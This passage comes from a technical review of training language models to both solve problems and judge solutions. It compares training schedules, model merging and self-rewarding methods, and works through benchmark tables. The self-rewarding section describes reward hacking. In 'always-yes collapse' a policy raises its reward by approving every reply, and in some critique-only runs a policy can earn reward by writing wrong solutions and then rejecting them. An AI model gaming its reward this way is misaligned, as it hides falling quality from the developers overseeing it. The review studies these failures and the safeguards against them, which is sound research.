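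FABSVer took 51% to 71% of the training time of existing methods, and the researchers report better solving and judging at all three model sizes they tested. Joining the outputs may not account for all of these gains, because the method also periodically replaces the reference copy of the model with the current policy. The researchers prove that the policy's average reward can't exceed its KL divergence from the reference by more than a constant, so a fixed reference can limit improvement. Replacing it lets the policy move further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of distance predicts forgetting, so a test of instruction following is especially worthwhile here.

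### Results against plain mixing

Chen and colleagues compared four schedules on Qwen2.5 models, each lasting 1,000 training steps. In task-only RL, the policy solved problems throughout. The mixed schedule followed the method of Zhang and colleagues. In the judging-first schedule, the policy judged its own solutions for 400 steps, then solved problems for 600. In the alternating schedule, it solved problems for some steps, judged the solutions from those steps, then repeated the cycle. The table gives average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

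| Model | Task-only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating scored highest at every model size. Mixing helped the smallest model, made no difference to the middle one and scored 1.7 points below task-only RL at 7B. The 7B result is the main evidence against mixing in this experiment, and it depends on the choice of benchmarks.

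| 7B model, average on | Task-only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 | 33.2 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 34.7 |
| MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench | 44.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 46.0 |

The first row covers 100 problems in total. The researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the chance that a few problems happen to suit one model. Mixing may really have hurt on hard contest problems, but it did not make the 7B model worse at mathematics in general. On the three larger benchmarks, it beat task-only RL by 1.5 points and did as well as either schedule that separated critique and task training.

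When judging came first, the 600 steps of solving that followed seem to have added almost nothing. The averages are within half a point of those from 1,000 steps of judging alone, which were 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4.

LLaVA-Critic-R1, the project on questions about images, is a stronger reason for caution. Wang and colleagues used 40,000 critique examples and 70,000 tasks to train the same starting model in five ways. The third column averages the 22 benchmarks that don't test judging.

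| Training | Examples | Answering questions | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Critiques only | 40,000 | 56.41 | 68.1 |
| Tasks only | 70,000 | 56.72 | 57.2 |
| Mixed | 110,000 | 55.53 | 64.9 |
| Critiques, then tasks | 110,000 | 56.53 | 62.9 |
| Tasks, then critiques | 110,000 | 57.54 | 64.9 |

The mixed model scored below the task-only model on 19 of the 22 benchmarks, although its training data included all the same tasks plus 40,000 critiques. The model trained on tasks and then critiques gave the best answers and judged as well as the mixed model.

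The last three runs drew on the same examples, so the amount of data can't explain why mixing came last among them. The best run's 0.8-point lead over task-only RL, however, may come from its 57% more examples rather than from the order of training. The task-only model is also ThinkLite-VL-7B, a strong model from a separate project, and the best run started from it. If its developers had tuned its training well, the task-only run and the best run benefited, and the mixed run did not. Critique training in this project worked best when stopped at around 350 steps, so the mixed run may have stopped at a worse point. Each schedule had only one run, so a gap of 1 or 2 points needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

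### Why the order might matter

The judging scores of Wang and colleagues only partly fit one possible explanation, that a later stage overwrites an earlier one, which would mean a developer should finish with the skill that matters most. Training on tasks lowered judging scores by 4.8 points when it came first and by 5.2 when it came second. The model that finished with tasks still scored 5.7 points higher on judging than the model never trained on critiques, so it kept most of what it had learned about judging. The question-answering results directly contradict the explanation, because the model that finished with critiques answered better than the one that finished with tasks.

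A different explanation is that the two kinds of data pull the parameters in conflicting directions, and that separating them in time avoids the conflict. This fits the fact that every separated schedule beat mixing, in both studies. But separation does less than one might think. Let $g_s$ and $g_c$ be the gradients for solving and judging, and $\eta$ the step size. One solving step followed by one judging step leads to

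$$\theta + \eta\, g_s(\theta) + \eta\, g_c\big(\theta + \eta\, g_s(\theta)\big) \approx \theta + \eta\,\big(g_s(\theta) + g_c(\theta)\big)$$

which is almost exactly where one mixed step leads. If the gradients conflict, they still partly cancel. For separation to matter, the phases must be long enough for the policy to change noticeably between them, or something other than the conflict must be at work.

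The optimiser may be one reason alternating would work differently from mixing. Adam, the most common optimiser, scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A small critique gradient has little influence in a mixed step with a large task gradient, but in a separate judging phase Adam scales it up to a full-sized update. Alternating could therefore raise the effective weight of critiques without changing their number. Chen and colleagues' remark that solving dominates training in earlier joint methods fits this explanation. The RISE sweep is some evidence against it, because adding many more critiques changed solving very little.

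The choice of candidate solutions could also matter. Chen and colleagues balance right and wrong solutions when they train on judging. If their mixed runs selected candidates as Zhang and colleagues did, without balancing them, that may be why mixing did worse. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, random selection lowered the solving score by 2 points compared with the balanced filter, which is more than the mixed 7B model's deficit.

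None of these explanations accounts for the difference between the two orders in LLaVA-Critic-R1. The scores do suggest that the model learned much the same things from tasks and critiques, because most of the improvement came from whichever stage was first. Task training raised the untrained model's answering score by about 3 points, and critique training then added 0.8. In the reverse order, critique training added 2.7 points and task training added only 0.1. Training on tasks first therefore ended about one point higher, a difference that could be chance.

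The gradient measurements suggested earlier would test the conflict directly. If the angle between the two gradients is usually below 90 degrees, then to a first approximation an update for one skill also helps the other, and conflict can't be the reason that mixing does worse.

### Avoiding a shared mixture

A developer who worries about interference can train the critic as a separate model and leave the solver unchanged, as Xi and colleagues did in Critique-RL. Training the critic then can't damage the solver, but the solver doesn't learn from judging either. Its answers improve only when it receives a critique and revises them.

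Merging keeps the training separate and still produces a single model, an option that *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examines. Two copies of a model with parameters $\theta_0$ go through separate training, one on tasks and one on critiques, which gives $\theta_s$ and $\theta_c$. The merged model has parameters

$$\theta = \theta_0 + a\,(\theta_s - \theta_0) + b\,(\theta_c - \theta_0)$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, this is the average of the two. The developer can try many values of $a$ and $b$ without further training, whereas each new mixing ratio needs a new training run. The method assumes that the two sets of changes still work when added together, but they may not, because each copy was trained without the other's changes. Testing this on LLaVA-Critic-R1 and ThinkLite-VL-7B, which share a starting model, would take little compute.

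*ICRL* (2026), a method for learning to internalise self-critique, uses critiques to find better solutions and then trains the policy to produce such solutions without them. Suppose the policy fails to find the second-largest value in a list, reads a critique that mentions duplicates, and succeeds on a second attempt. That attempt had the critique in its prompt, but the prompt at test time will not. ICRL therefore reweights such successes to fit the prompt without the critique.

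The standard correction for such a mismatch multiplies each token's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, c,\, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the problem, $c$ the critique and $y_{<t}$ the solution so far. If the policy removes duplicates with probability 0.5 after reading the critique and 0.05 without it, that step gets a weight of 0.1. The correction keeps training close to what the policy might do unaided, but it also shrinks the lesson most where the critique helped most. Like Critique-Guided Distillation, this approach uses critiques as an aid to solving. A developer who also wants a good judge still has to reward the judging.

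### Costs in computation

Generating outputs takes up much of the computation in reinforcement learning, so the number of outputs gives a first estimate of the total. With $N$ problems, $k$ solutions to each and $m$ critiques of every solution, Pan and colleagues count $N k (1+m)$ outputs, compared with $N k$ for task-only RL. One critique per solution therefore doubles the number of outputs. However, few methods critique every solution, and some reuse existing solutions. The next table gives estimated output counts based on the settings in each paper.

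| Method | Outputs, if task-only RL writes 1 |
|---|---|
| Solution and verdict in one output, Pan and colleagues | 1, slightly longer |
| Half solutions, half judgments of pairs, Singh and colleagues | 1 |
| Alternating phases, Chen and colleagues | about 1 |
| Small critique batch, Liu and colleagues | 1.125 |
| Judging for 400 of 1,000 steps, Chen and colleagues | 1.4 |
| Tasks and critiques in any order, Wang and colleagues | about 1.6 |
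| Critiques of a balanced pair, Yang and colleagues | up to 3 |

Alternating takes little compute because the judging phase reuses solutions from the solving phase. Judging first takes more because the policy has to write 1,024 solutions at each judging step just to judge them. The estimate for Wang and colleagues assumes one pass through the data.

These counts don't account for length. A critique may be much shorter than a solution, and a prompt with two programs takes longer to process than a problem alone. Removing the critiques from RISE at its default setting would save at most 11% of the outputs, so FABSVer's saving of 29% to 49% in training time implies a comparison with methods in which the model judges far more of its solutions, or some gain from faster learning.

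The alternatives to a shared mixture add work in other places. Merging requires two full training runs, which can happen in parallel, and almost no further work. A separate critic also needs its own training run, and the developer has to keep two models in use afterwards. Learning from critique-guided retries requires a first attempt, a critique and a second attempt, while task-only RL needs only the first attempt.

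Matching the number of outputs would give Yang and colleagues a stricter baseline. Their task-only runs generated five solutions per problem but could have generated up to 15. At the 7B model's early success rate of about 10%, 15 solutions would have raised the share of problems with both right and wrong solutions from 41% to about 79%, so the model would have learned from nearly twice as many problems at each step of task-only RL.

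## What carries over to other tasks and uses

Most of the scores above come from problems that resemble the training data. A developer may also want a jointly trained model to do well in other subjects, judge other models' answers, pick the best of its own, or improve at tasks that can't be scored by a script. Doing well on one of these is weak evidence that the model will do well on the others.

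### Logic puzzles and computer use

Ruan and colleagues tested their 4B programming models on four tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. The models had to calculate with dates and durations (Time Arithmetic), identify whom a pronoun refers to (DisambiguationQA), deduce from clues who owns what (Zebra Puzzles), and decide whether a conclusion follows from rules that may conflict (BoardgameQA). Scores are percentages.

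| Task | Untrained | Task-only RL | 20% critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Arithmetic | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| DisambiguationQA | 43.3 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Zebra Puzzles | 36.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| BoardgameQA | 66.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

The paper emphasises the mixed model's gain of 6.1 points over the untrained one. Task-only RL produced 2.1 of those points, so the critiques added at most 4.0. Reinforcement learning often helps in subjects it did not cover. For example, *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with a separate 120-billion-parameter model as judge. The smaller model's MATH-500 score rose from 87.6 to 90.2, although its training data contained no mathematics and it never practised judging.

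The full benchmark has 23 tasks, and the paper does not say why it uses these four. The label "logic reasoning" doesn't explain the choice, because the four include DisambiguationQA, which is largely about language, and leave out Boolean Expressions and Web of Lies, two logic tasks in the same benchmark.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how the researchers chose the four tasks. Suppose the difference between two equally good models on a single task varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the researchers fixed the four tasks in advance, the average lead across them has a standard deviation of $3.5/\sqrt4 = 1.75$ points, and 4.0 points is more than twice that. But if they had run all 23 tasks and reported the best four, chance alone would produce an average lead of about 5 points. Nothing suggests that they did this, but only the other 19 scores could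 rule it out.

These scores also come from the same two training runs as the 4B programming results, so a lucky run could have raised both. The mixed model's longer reasoning could also explain the lead, as it could for the programming results. Still, the lead is larger here than the 1.5 points on the programming benchmarks, which is surprising if training on critiques improves only programming. Running the full benchmark on the published 8B models would be a check that needs little compute.

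The evidence on computer use is weaker. In LLaVA-Critic-R1, Wang and colleagues found small gains from critique-only RL, about three more tasks out of 369 on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, and about seven more out of 300 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. The critique-only model also reasoned before acting, while the untrained model did not, so some of the difference may come from the prompt.

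All four comparison models trained on visual tasks scored zero on OSWorld, although their common starting model solved about ten tasks. Further critique training on one of them, ThinkLite, did not restore the ability. Yet ThinkLite scored 15.3% on Online-Mind2Web, slightly above the starting model, so it had not lost the ability to use computers in general. Perhaps it no longer produced actions in the format OSWorld requires. If so, training on task data caused the change in format, and training on critique data avoided it.

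### Solutions by other models

Chen and colleagues trained each model to judge its own mathematical solutions. The models also got better at judging solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Untrained | Task-only RL | Critique-only RL | Lead over task-only RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
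| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 0.7 |

The benefit over task-only RL shrinks quickly with model size and nearly disappears at 7B. This may be because a more capable model can check an answer by solving the problem itself, so training it to solve problems also improves its checking. With only three sizes and one run each, the result at 7B could also be due to chance.

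The paper doesn't give the share of right solutions in this test, so we don't know what a judge that approves everything would score. That score could be high, since DeepSeek's model solves more than 90% of MATH-500. The 1.5B model's large gain might then come partly from approving more solutions. Separate accuracies on right and wrong solutions would show whether this is so. The comparison tests training on critique data alone, so it also doesn't show how well a mixture would do.

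In the image experiments, training only on visual tasks usually made models worse at judging answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on VLRewardBench and MM-RLHF, two benchmarks in which a model compares other models' answers. Critique-only RL raised both scores, but the four models trained on visual tasks scored below the untrained model in seven of eight cases. One of them, Vision-R1, scored only 29.3 and 35.3. Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so Vision-R1 probably often declared a tie or gave no usable verdict.

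LLaVA-Critic-R1 was trained on other models' answers in the same two-answer format as its test, so its test required less transfer than Chen and colleagues' did. Each test covered the same subject area as the training data. A model that learned to judge mathematics may still judge programs or essays poorly.

### Choosing among the policy's own answers

A model that can both solve and judge could write many answers and submit the one it judges best. Ruan and colleagues tried this with their mixed 4B model on LiveCodeBench. The model wrote ten programs for each problem and then 64 critiques of each program. They submitted the program with the most T verdicts, and broke ties in favour of the one whose critiques had the shortest reasoning. This did not improve the score.

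Wang and colleagues had much better results with questions about images. Their critique-only model wrote 128 answers to each question and compared them in pairs. The winner of each pair advanced until one answer remained, which took seven rounds and 127 comparisons. The researchers also ran the same procedure with the untrained model as judge, and tried a majority vote. In the last row of the table, a question counts as solved if any of the 128 answers is right.

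| Choice of answer | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 74.0 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.1 | 54.9 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 67.4 | 58.3 |
| Untrained model as judge | 77.1 | 55.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| Critique-only model as judge | 78.9 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Perfect choice | 94.8 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.9 |

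Both judges chose from the critique-only model's answers, so the 4.6-point gap between them comes from judging ability. This comparison is one of the cleaner demonstrations that critique training has a practical use beyond solving problems.

The last row is a misleading target for the judge because MMStar and most of MMMU offer only a few options per question, so even random guessing would almost always produce the right answer at least once in 128 tries. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the large gap to that row as a sign that the judge is still far from optimal.

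A knockout can find a right answer that a majority vote misses. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the answers are right, and the judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one with probability $a$. After one round, the fraction of right answers is

$$f' = f^2 + 2a\,f(1-f)$$

The first term covers pairs of two right answers, and the second covers mixed pairs. With $f = 0.3$ and $a = 0.6$, seven rounds raise the chance of a right final answer from 30% to 63%. A majority vote would nearly always fail on this question if 40% of the answers agreed on the same wrong result. But the knockout also magnifies a bad judge's errors, so with $a = 0.4$ the chance falls from 30% to 9%. The formula assumes independent judgments, which is optimistic when many answers contain the same mistake.

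Good judging can also make up for weaker solving. The model trained on tasks and then on critiques gave better single answers than the critique-only model, averaging 57.2 on these five benchmarks, but scored lower on the judging tests. When each model chose among 128 of its own answers, the critique-only model averaged slightly higher, at 64.0 compared with 63.5.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller benefit in mathematics. They repeated the majority-vote test of their 1.5B models, combining the vote with each model's own verdicts. Averaged over four benchmarks, the verdicts raised the critique-only model's score from 25.1 to 26.6, but lowered the untrained model's from 23.1 to 22.2 and the task-only model's from 23.4 to 22.6. More than half of the critique-only model's gain comes from AIME25, where it amounts to one problem out of 30, and its score on Minerva did not change. The pattern still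 makes sense, since a poor judge adds noise to a vote. The researchers report this test only for the 1.5B models, where critique training had given the largest lead in judging.

The proof-writing model of Shao and colleagues could also recognise its better work. It made 32 independent attempts at each problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, then scored its own proofs. The proofs it scored highest were clearly better than average, at least according to the researchers' own verifier.

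Ruan and colleagues explain their negative result by saying that critique practice improves the reasoning before an answer but doesn't enable a model to judge its finished answer once that reasoning is no longer available. The first claim has some support from the experiment with deliberately corrupted solutions, where Chen and colleagues' critique-only model was better at recovering from mistakes partway through a solution.

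The second half of the explanation fits the other evidence poorly. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the judge receives the problem and the final solution without the reasoning trace, yet its verdicts improved the vote. The proofs are weaker evidence, because a written proof contains much of its own reasoning and the model wrote and assessed each proof in the same output. Ruan and colleagues' own training data is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation, because every critique prompt showed a finished program without reasoning, and the policy earned reward for judging it correctly. If the policy learned that task, missing reasoning can't by itself explain the failure, and if it didn't, the problem lies in the critique training.

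Several differences between the experiments could explain the result instead:

- The policy trained on programs by a larger model that did not reason at length and solved only 32.2% of the training problems. The untrained 4B policy solved 43.7%. Its own mistakes may be subtler than the ones it practised on.
- The training labels accepted programs that passed just over 80% of short tests, while LiveCodeBench requires a program to pass every test. The policy may have learned to approve programs that are nearly right.
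- Separate verdicts compare programs badly if most of them receive approval. The Qwen3 model of Singh and colleagues had this problem when it rated programs separately.
- A policy can repeat its own misunderstanding. If it overlooks the word "distinct" in the second-largest problem, it writes `sorted(nums)[-2]` and then approves it. Sixty-four critiques with the same misreading are hardly better than one.

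A lack of good candidates is a less likely cause. By the earlier estimate from the training problems, the untrained 4B model would solve about 57% of them at least once in eight attempts, compared with 43.7% in a single attempt. A perfect judge could therefore have raised accuracy by about 13 points on similar problems. To test their explanation, Ruan and colleagues could repeat the selection with the reasoning attached to each program, then with pairwise comparisons and no reasoning. They could also report how often the policy judges its own programs correctly, which would show whether it had become a useful judge.

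### When the policy supplies its own reward

Most of the RL experiments above check verdicts against a source outside the policy, such as tests, an answer key, or preference labels from people or GPT. Advice and essays have no tests or answer key. One way to apply RL to them is to use the policy's own judgments as the reward.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early version of this idea, mixed judging data with task data in supervised fine-tuning. The task data were people's replies to instructions, and each judging example contained a justification and a score out of 5 for such a reply, based on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The trained model then wrote several replies to new prompts, scored them, and learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The judging examples improved performance, though they were not strictly necessary, because a model that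 follows instructions can also follow an instruction to judge. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), methods of this kind do poorly in mathematics. That paper has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

Dash and colleagues studied a reinforcement learning version in May 2026. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Before training, another model turns it into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply has exactly three bullet points. Training then repeats these steps:

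1. The policy writes eight replies.
2. The same policy answers each checklist question about each reply several times.
3. A reply passes a question if at least 75% of the answers are "yes".
4. A reply that passes every question earns a reward of 1. Any other reply earns the share of questions it passed, multiplied by a constant $\beta$.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

With eight votes per question, a reply that contains three bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word might receive 8, 7 and 2 "yes" votes. It passes two of the three questions and earns $\tfrac23\beta$.

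The difficulty is that each update also changes the judge. Let $R_\theta(x,y)$ be the reward that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to reply $y$. The average reward changes with the parameters in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

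The first term makes well-rated replies more likely. The second raises the ratings, and would be zero if the judge were separate and fixed. A policy trained to increase this total can therefore gain reward by approving more replies without writing better ones. Dash and colleagues add that a model tends to be overconfident about the replies it writes most easily, so the judge is least reliable on the replies it rates most often during training.

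They call the result "always-yes collapse". Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. Once the judge approves everything, all eight replies earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing left to learn from. Because approval is the reward here, the incentive is the opposite of the one in some of the critique-only runs. In those runs, an independent label penalized false approval, and the policy could earn reward by writing wrong solutions and rejecting them.

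Dash and colleagues counteract the drift by training the policy on judging as well. Some examples have known labels, which they call gold examples. Others come from the policy's recent replies and use its own votes as labels, but only when the votes are fairly clear. At least 75% "yes" counts as a positive label and at most 37.5% as a negative one. They also penalise "yes" votes on replies that failed at least one question. The combined objective is

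$$J = J_{\text{write}} + \lambda_v\,J_{\text{judge}} - \lambda_p\,J_{\text{yes}}$$

where $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the judging practice and the penalty.

When a reply fails overall, the penalty discourages correct "yes" votes as well as mistaken ones. In the Paris example, it discourages both the mistaken votes about the forbidden word and the correct ones about the three bullet points. Too strong a penalty could therefore make the judge reject good work. This is consistent with the first two trained rows of the next table, which gives IFEval scores after 100 steps.

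| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89 |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, $\lambda_p = 0.5$ | 74.77 |
| Weaker penalty, $\lambda_p = 0.1$ | 75.56 |
| Recent replies added | 76.27 |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.02 |

The total gain corresponds to about 17 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the gain measured with each change to the method corresponds to about four or five. The overall gain is plausible, but single runs can't establish that every component helps.

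The gain also may not come from self-reward. In a separate run, Dash and colleagues used the initial policy as a fixed judge, and the score after 200 steps was 73.83, no better than before training, so the policy's original judgments contained little useful information. In the self-judging runs, the gold examples supplied outside information, and practice in judging may have improved the policy's replies directly, as critique-only RL did in mathematics. All the trained rows in the table include gold examples. A run with the judging practice but without the self-reward would show how much the self-reward contributes.

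Stronger outside judges helped far more, with 20- and 120-billion-parameter models raising IFEval to 82.4% and 84.0% after 200 steps. In a separate check, even the larger judge wrongly approved about 29% of unmet requirements, so a fairly lenient judge can still be useful if the policy can't make it more lenient.

The safeguards might only delay the collapse, because the stabilised runs lasted 100 steps and the collapse is documented at step 400. The researchers detected the collapse with IFEval's automatic checks, which they had hidden from training. A developer using self-judging on essays would see the reward rise and have no exact score to show that quality was falling. The qualities of a good essay are also harder to divide into yes-or-no questions than a request for three bullet points.

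A judge that scores better on judging tests does not necessarily provide better rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before scoring were more accurate on fixed tests at every size, but they often did worse than the other judges when used to supply rewards during training. As the policy changes, it produces writing unlike that in the fixed test, including writing that exploits the judge's weaknesses. The judges in that study rewarded a separate model, but a policy that judges itself has the same problem, and training also changes how it judges.

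### Reports on large models

Developers of large models also combine judging and solving, but they report few measurements of the combination's effect. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 in rounds, first training a verifier and then using it as the starting point for the proof writer. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both verify and write proofs.

The researchers began with proofs scored by experts and later automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further runs checked whether the faults it named were real. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a valid fault, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert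 judgments.

In the paper's tests, proof quality rose as the model assessed and revised its work over up to eight attempts, which shows that the self-assessments were useful at test time. Whether learning to judge also made the model better at writing a proof on the first attempt is unclear, because the paper reports no comparison with a proof writer trained without the verifier stage or the self-assessment reward.

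*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that acts as its own critic on tasks such as creative writing, comparing its replies in pairs against written criteria. The critic first learns to judge through supervised training on preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers continue updating it with the policy's outputs on problems that a script can check, so that its judgments on other tasks stay accurate. Those outputs play a role similar to Dash and colleagues' gold examples.

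The developers credit this approach with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding users' intentions, but they don't report its effect separately. A comparison run with a fixed critic would test whether practice on checkable problems improves the critic's judgments of creative writing.
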